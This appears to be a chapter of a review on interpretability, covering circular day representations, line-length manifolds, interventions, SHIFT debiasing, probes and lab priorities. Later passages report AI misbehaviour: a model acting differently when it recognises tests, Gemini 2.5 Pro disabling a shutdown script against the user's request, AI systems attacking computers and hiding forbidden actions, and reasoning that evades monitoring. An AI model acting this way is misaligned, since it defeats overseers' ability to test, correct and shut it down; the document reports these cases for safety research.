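Some features may need several dimensions rather than a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for multidimensional features that don't break down into simpler ones. Latitude and longitude don't count as one feature if they vary independently, and neither do dog breeds if only one is present at a time. The team grouped similar entries in autoencoder dictionaries and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order, as did the months.

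A circle would make calendar arithmetic convenient. Neighbouring days on it are about 51 degrees apart, so a model could find the day two days after Monday by rotating Monday's position by about 103 degrees. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 such questions about days and 125 of 144 about months.

To test whether the model uses the circle, Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on it to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation at that token. The circle they found with the autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the task. But GPT-2 also has these circles and got only 8 of the 49 questions about days right, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

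The experiment shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but it doesn't show that the model adds by rotating. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method. When asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

The researchers copied the part of the activation that holds the result from questions about months into ordinary addition prompts. The model then output the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Sums of 9 and 21 both mean September, so they would share a position on a circle of 12 months, but they produced different numbers. The researchers couldn't reliably find the circle of months or days for the answer in the layer where the model combines the two inputs. It appeared only several layers later.

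Other circles do contribute to the addition. The team found 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's MLP, that track the sum on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. A circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position. Removing these neurons cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the layer's other MLP neurons instead cut it only to 86%. The interventions showed where the model did the addition, and the circles helped explain what the neurons contributed.

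It also isn't clear that every point on the circle of days means something. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly closer to Sunday than "Monday" does, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but found that phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

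They then gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the activation equally far in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day, but not in the positions between days on the circle.

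When a sentence could have meant either of two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along the arc between those days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle. Since there are only seven days, the same may not hold for quantities that vary smoothly.

### Counting characters in a line

The number of characters in a line of text is a better example of a continuous feature. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The input doesn't state the width or the current line's length, so the model has to work out the width from earlier lines, keep track of the current length, and determine whether the next word will fit.

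The team found ten features, each active over a different range of character counts in a line, such as 35 to 55. Most counts activated two of them. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation. The ten features lie along the curve, and combining neighbouring ones reproduces the points between them quite accurately. One can therefore describe the same representation as ten overlapping features or as one curved feature.

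The model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions made its predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a line of 42 characters, replacing the count with other values also changed whether the model predicted a break.

In this mechanism, attention heads compare the current count with the line's width. If each were represented as a single number along one direction, a head's score would rise as either number grew. A count of 45 would then get a higher score with a width of 100 than with a width of 50, even though the line is much closer to its end when the width is 50.

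A curve avoids this problem. As a simplified example, suppose the model places a count i and a width k on a circle, two degrees per character. Their dot product is then cos(2(k − i)°), which is highest when they are equal. An attention head can rotate the counts forward by 10 degrees, so that the dot product is highest with five characters left. But it is still 0.87 with 20 characters left, so the peak is not very sharp. Larger steps would sharpen it but would make distant counts overlap sooner. With more dimensions, the curve can bend more sharply without running into itself.

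In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose QK matrices align each character count with a slightly larger line width. The size of this offset varies between heads. A single head would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left, but the heads' combined output distinguishes the two cases. The model's late layers represent the remaining space and the next word's length in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

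The team needed both descriptions to find this out. They first tried to work without learned features, but they didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the current count, or that it stores the width at line breaks. They also looked for a single direction, but the representation was curved. An attribution graph of features showed them which quantities the model used and where.

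The features alone gave a fragmented account, with many interactions between features for different ranges. Once the team recognised the curve, they could describe these interactions as one rotation. They call the extra complication of the feature description a "complexity tax". But the geometric description depended on knowing the exact count for every token, and the team still used ordinary features for parts of the task that concerned meaning, such as choosing the next word.

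This case also eases one of the Apollo researchers' worries, that an autoencoder might divide a curve into arbitrary pieces, because dictionaries of different sizes had features with very similar ranges, although some features split according to the line's width. The team suspects that the start of the line gives the features a natural anchor. The result may therefore not hold for curves without a starting point, such as circles.

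### What interventions can establish

Supporters of the feature view reply that, as well as observing activations, they change features and check the effects. Changing the count altered where Haiku broke the line, and replacing Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento". Such specific effects would be surprising if the features were just patterns in the data.

But a successful intervention can fit more than one explanation. In the network that adds x and y, moving the input along the curve from (1, 1) to (2, 4) changes the answer from 2 to 6, as we would expect if the network used the curve. Only an input off the curve, such as (1, 3), shows that the network treats the two numbers separately. Similarly, replacing Monday with Thursday changes the answer whether a model adds by rotation or by ordinary arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues distinguished the two methods by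 testing sums such as 9 and 21, for which the two explanations predict different results.

Interventions are also imprecise. If a researcher's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the one the model uses, steering along it still produces 80% of the intended change, so the effect doesn't show that the direction is exactly right. An edit can also work through a direction that the network doesn't normally use, as in the earlier three-number example, which was based on *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

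Researchers can also use information from later layers when they train the dictionary, as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes. The method replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's output, runs the rest of the model as usual, and penalises any change in the final predictions as well as the number and strength of active features. In the network that squares numbers, such an autoencoder would only need to preserve the part of h along (1, 2, 2). Training the dictionary this way largely answers the objection that dictionaries describe patterns the model never uses.

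Training a dictionary on the model's final output doesn't settle how to divide up the information the model uses. A single entry for "blue egg" preserves the predictions just as well as separate entries for "blue" and "egg", and it still incurs a lower sparsity penalty. This training can also allow a wider range of solutions, as the seed tests on transcoders suggested.

The Apollo researchers think end-to-end training is a step in the right direction, but doubt that any standard version solves all their examples. They also point out that anyone who needs later layers to choose the features has accepted their main argument, that one layer's activations are not enough. They are right about that, but this doesn't show that features are the wrong units once researchers take later layers into account.

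One reader commented on their post that a dictionary is valuable even if it divides concepts differently from the model, as long as people can understand it. They replied that the same defence would apply to the network's raw neurons, which also contain all the information. The reader answered that people can learn much more from concepts such as "red" and "square" than from a list of neuron values.

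Another commenter argued that the meanings of features are essential for safety. A classifier's weights may show exactly how it separates A from B, but nobody can tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are. The same weights could be safe for one kind of input and dangerous for another.

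## What each description is good for

People who argue about features and circuits often want different things from a description. Someone checking a classifier for bias needs to know which properties of a text it responds to, while a person tracing an arithmetic error needs to know which step went wrong. Some researchers conclude that neither description is better in general and that the choice should depend on the question.

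### Two traditions in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a version of this argument first. In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer contrasted two ways of explaining cognition: by individual neurons and the connections between them, or by the joint activity of whole populations, treated as a point moving through a space. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied the contrast to AI in *Representation Engineering*. They placed circuit research in the first category and their own work, which reads and changes directions in a model's activations, in the second. The match is rough because many circuits now have feature directions as their nodes.

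Research on brains and artificial networks supports both traditions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* describes a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task details from the population's activity after excluding the individually selective neurons. But other researchers have found single units in artificial networks that have clear meanings and change the network's behaviour when manipulated. The paper therefore recommends treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. For example, a researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information.

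Researchers needed both kinds of description to understand an experiment on mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern of activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the wait ended. Each side can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. The researchers had to look at the whole population of neurons to see the recovery, and at the connection between the two sides to explain it.

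### Part of a network in detail, or all of it in outline

Researchers also have to choose how much of a network to cover. The indirect object circuit explains step by step how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence, but not how the model handles computer code. We can also describe an image classifier as detecting curves in its early layers and combining them into objects in later ones. That description applies to every image, but it is too vague to predict the exact output for any of them.

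An outline of the whole network can help researchers choose which parts to study closely, and those studies can then test the outline. For example, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 were good evidence for the general account of image classifiers because Olah and colleagues had worked out the detectors' connections in detail.

Mueller and colleagues discuss the choice of unit in terms of cause and effect. Suppose a model refuses a request, either because it detected something toxic or only because the request mentioned a particular demographic group. If researchers replace a whole layer's activations, they may learn that the layer matters, but they change both signals at once. With separate directions for toxicity and for the group, they could test each explanation.

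The drawback is that researchers have to find those directions first, whereas they can simply test every neuron. But if the relevant unit is a set of neurons, they can't test every set, since a layer of 3,072 neurons has more than 10⁹²⁴ of them. Mueller and colleagues also consider whether a unit is a *bottleneck* that the relevant information has to pass through. An attention head often isn't a bottleneck, as the backup name movers showed.

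Some researchers don't think the field has found the best units for describing what a neural network computes yet. They want new units that are easier to interpret for a given amount of computation and can capture more than linear structure. They also want standard tests for comparing different kinds of unit.

### Removing gender from a classifier

SHIFT, a method that Marks and colleagues introduced alongside sparse feature circuits, is one of the best demonstrations that features can be useful. It is meant for classifiers that have learned to rely on the wrong signal and whose training data can't show which signal is right.

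The researchers trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier that detected gender would do as well as one that detected profession. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

To apply SHIFT, they first found the 67 features that most affected the classifier's answers, from dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries each. For each feature, they read the texts that activated it and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Many of these concerned gender, such as one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further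 on the original, one-sided data.

The table shows the results on the balanced set, in per cent. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% would mean that it ignored gender. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
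| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

After SHIFT and further training, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although it had never seen a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. The further training didn't make it rely on gender again, presumably because the features it would have needed had been removed. The concept bottleneck, an existing method that classifies a text only by how closely it matches each concept in a list, did less well.

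In two other rows, the researchers chose what to remove by measuring its effect on the balanced set, which SHIFT isn't allowed to use. Human judgement did as well on average and better on the worst group. Removing neurons worked much less well, even with the extra information. The researchers had also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. As in their circuit comparison, though, these "neurons" weren't the hidden units of an MLP.

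SHIFT needs readable features and a way to rank them by their effect on the answer. It makes little use of the circuit's edges, because the person judges each feature separately. The test case was also easy in that gender is a familiar concept and the researchers had put the false signal there themselves. A person might not recognise an irrelevant feature in a task where nobody knows which signals should matter, such as predicting how a protein behaves.

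### When a simple probe is enough

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to detect a property in a model's activations. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes using sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary probes on tasks that included detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models forget particular knowledge. They mention one partial exception, a study in which autoencoder features were better for detecting personal information, though not when the text was all in English.

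The apparent conflict with SHIFT comes from a difference in the labels available for the two tasks. Given labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, an ordinary probe can find a useful direction by itself, using everything in the activations, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the biographies, no label separated profession from gender, so a person had to supply that distinction and needed readable features to do so.

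Nanda and colleagues similarly think autoencoders are powerful tools for finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or place. When researchers already know what they want to study, they usually do better to build a dataset for it.

Even the evidence on discovery needs careful interpretation. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged others to find it. Autoencoders helped, but the investigators also had access to the training data, which included obviously suspicious documents. Nanda and colleagues point out that some solutions therefore amounted to sophisticated text search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

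### Editing a model's emoticons

A description of the weights ought to be especially useful for editing them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make their small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" for a mouth. They had to change what the model does after it has detected that a colon begins an emoticon, because colons have many other uses and shouldn't always be followed by "o".

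Their decomposition contained several subcomponents that were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon. They picked one, with read vector v and write vector u, and replaced its share of the weight matrix:

u vᵀ → −α ô vᵀ

Here ô is the direction that makes "o" more likely, scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's input, vᵀx, is negative on emoticons. If the input is −2 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent writes +6 along the direction for "o". On other text the input is close to zero, so the edit should have little effect.

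The team compared this with *LoRA*, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They trained LoRA to produce "o" at the same places and penalised it for changing other predictions nearby. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general.

With only 10 training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, it had fewer in both cases. The manual edit was the first kind the team tried, and they expect better ones exist. They also call the example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents.

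The comparison is less one-sided than the scores suggest, because the decomposition was used to find LoRA's training examples, which were places where the chosen subcomponent mattered. However, the team measured success only where that subcomponent was active. If the model handled some emoticons with other subcomponents, the score wouldn't show that the edit had missed them.

This experiment supports fine-tuning when someone has 947 good examples and only wants to change the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues see more promise for manual edits when labelled examples are hard to get, or when people need to understand what the edit changed.

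### How the laboratories have moved

Results like these have changed what the largest interpretability teams work on. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

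They regret spending much of 2024 improving autoencoders' reconstruction scores. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but they didn't know what a slightly smaller error allowed anyone to do. They suspect that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. If so, a short description can be useful even if it is never complete.

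Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate fell to 0%, but partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They needed neither a circuit nor a full dictionary, and autoencoder features didn't work better than the simple direction. Nanda and colleagues note that if the direction also carried concepts related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. They doubt that this happened, but say that researchers should check.

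The DeepMind team sometimes studied a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down while it was solving maths problems, even after the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the reasoning the model wrote before acting and found that the model was confused about whether to finish the problems or permit the shutdown. When they specified in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied.

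That approach depends on models writing their reasoning down. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they may do so less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So researchers may need to look at activations where reading the output used to be enough.

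The update, published on 3 December 2026, describes a shift at Anthropic too. Its interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved towards describing models at other levels of abstraction and doing work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted long before anyone has a complete graph.

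These decisions are evidence about which work experienced researchers expect to produce useful results soon. They are weaker evidence about which description is correct, because a team could believe that a full decomposition exists and still think that finding it would take too long to be useful.

### Reading activations without a graph

A less detailed description can outline a whole model without making claims about how each part works. One example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper in which Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens. The paper argues that Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

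The lens shows which concepts a model represents partway through its layers. It is based on Jacobians, the tables that Olah used to compare transcoders with the original network. For each layer, researchers average the Jacobians over many token positions to get one matrix that converts an activation into a list of tokens. Someone studying how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas could use the lens to check whether "Texas" appears before the model answers.

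Because it uses Jacobians, the lens accounts for what the model does with an activation, unlike a dictionary trained on one layer. But averaging the Jacobians hides how the effect varies between texts, and some positions are noisy. If an entry is 1 at three positions and 9 at a fourth, the average is 3, which describes none of them. An improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate matrix for each, and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, this version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

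The lens can suggest that a model represents "Texas" internally, but not which heads or features produced that representation, or whether the model also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues needed an attribution graph to find that shortcut. The lens may be enough for an investigator who wants to check quickly what a model represented, but disabling one of the two routes requires the graph.

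### Whether usefulness carries over to new inputs

People who still want a correct decomposition argue that a description that works on today's tasks may not hold for new inputs. The original biography classifier, for example, relied on a signal that worked only on data like its training set. Marks and colleagues worry about the same problem in AI training, where a model may learn to do what its overseers approve of instead of what they want. These behaviors look identical as long as the overseers can judge the model's work correctly.

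Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder's description of a model may not predict how the model behaves on another kind of data, and their lookup table of components would be useless on any new text. They want components that are good candidates for the network's real mechanisms, though they concede that this assumes such mechanisms exist.

Nanda and colleagues take this danger seriously. In their example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They recommend testing methods on different data and continuing to look for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. The two camps agree more here than their slogans suggest, because Nanda and colleagues also count predicting a model's behaviour as a task. A researcher who wants to understand a circuit can therefore validate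 that understanding by predicting the effect of a new intervention.

They disagree more about what to do when a method has not yet had any practical success. The DeepMind team suggests that researchers exploring an idea stop after a fixed period, often about two weeks, and check whether it helps with some task. One reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its expected uses. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should pursue open-ended research, but think too many people already prefer it.

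*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers judge interpretability methods against baselines that ignore the model's internals and take less effort. This favors work that beats those baselines, which may not be the work that produced the most understanding. SHIFT shows that a method can sometimes do both, but an autoencoder that did worse than a linear probe on a benchmark for detecting harmful requests might still have captured something true about the model that the benchmark doesn't measure.
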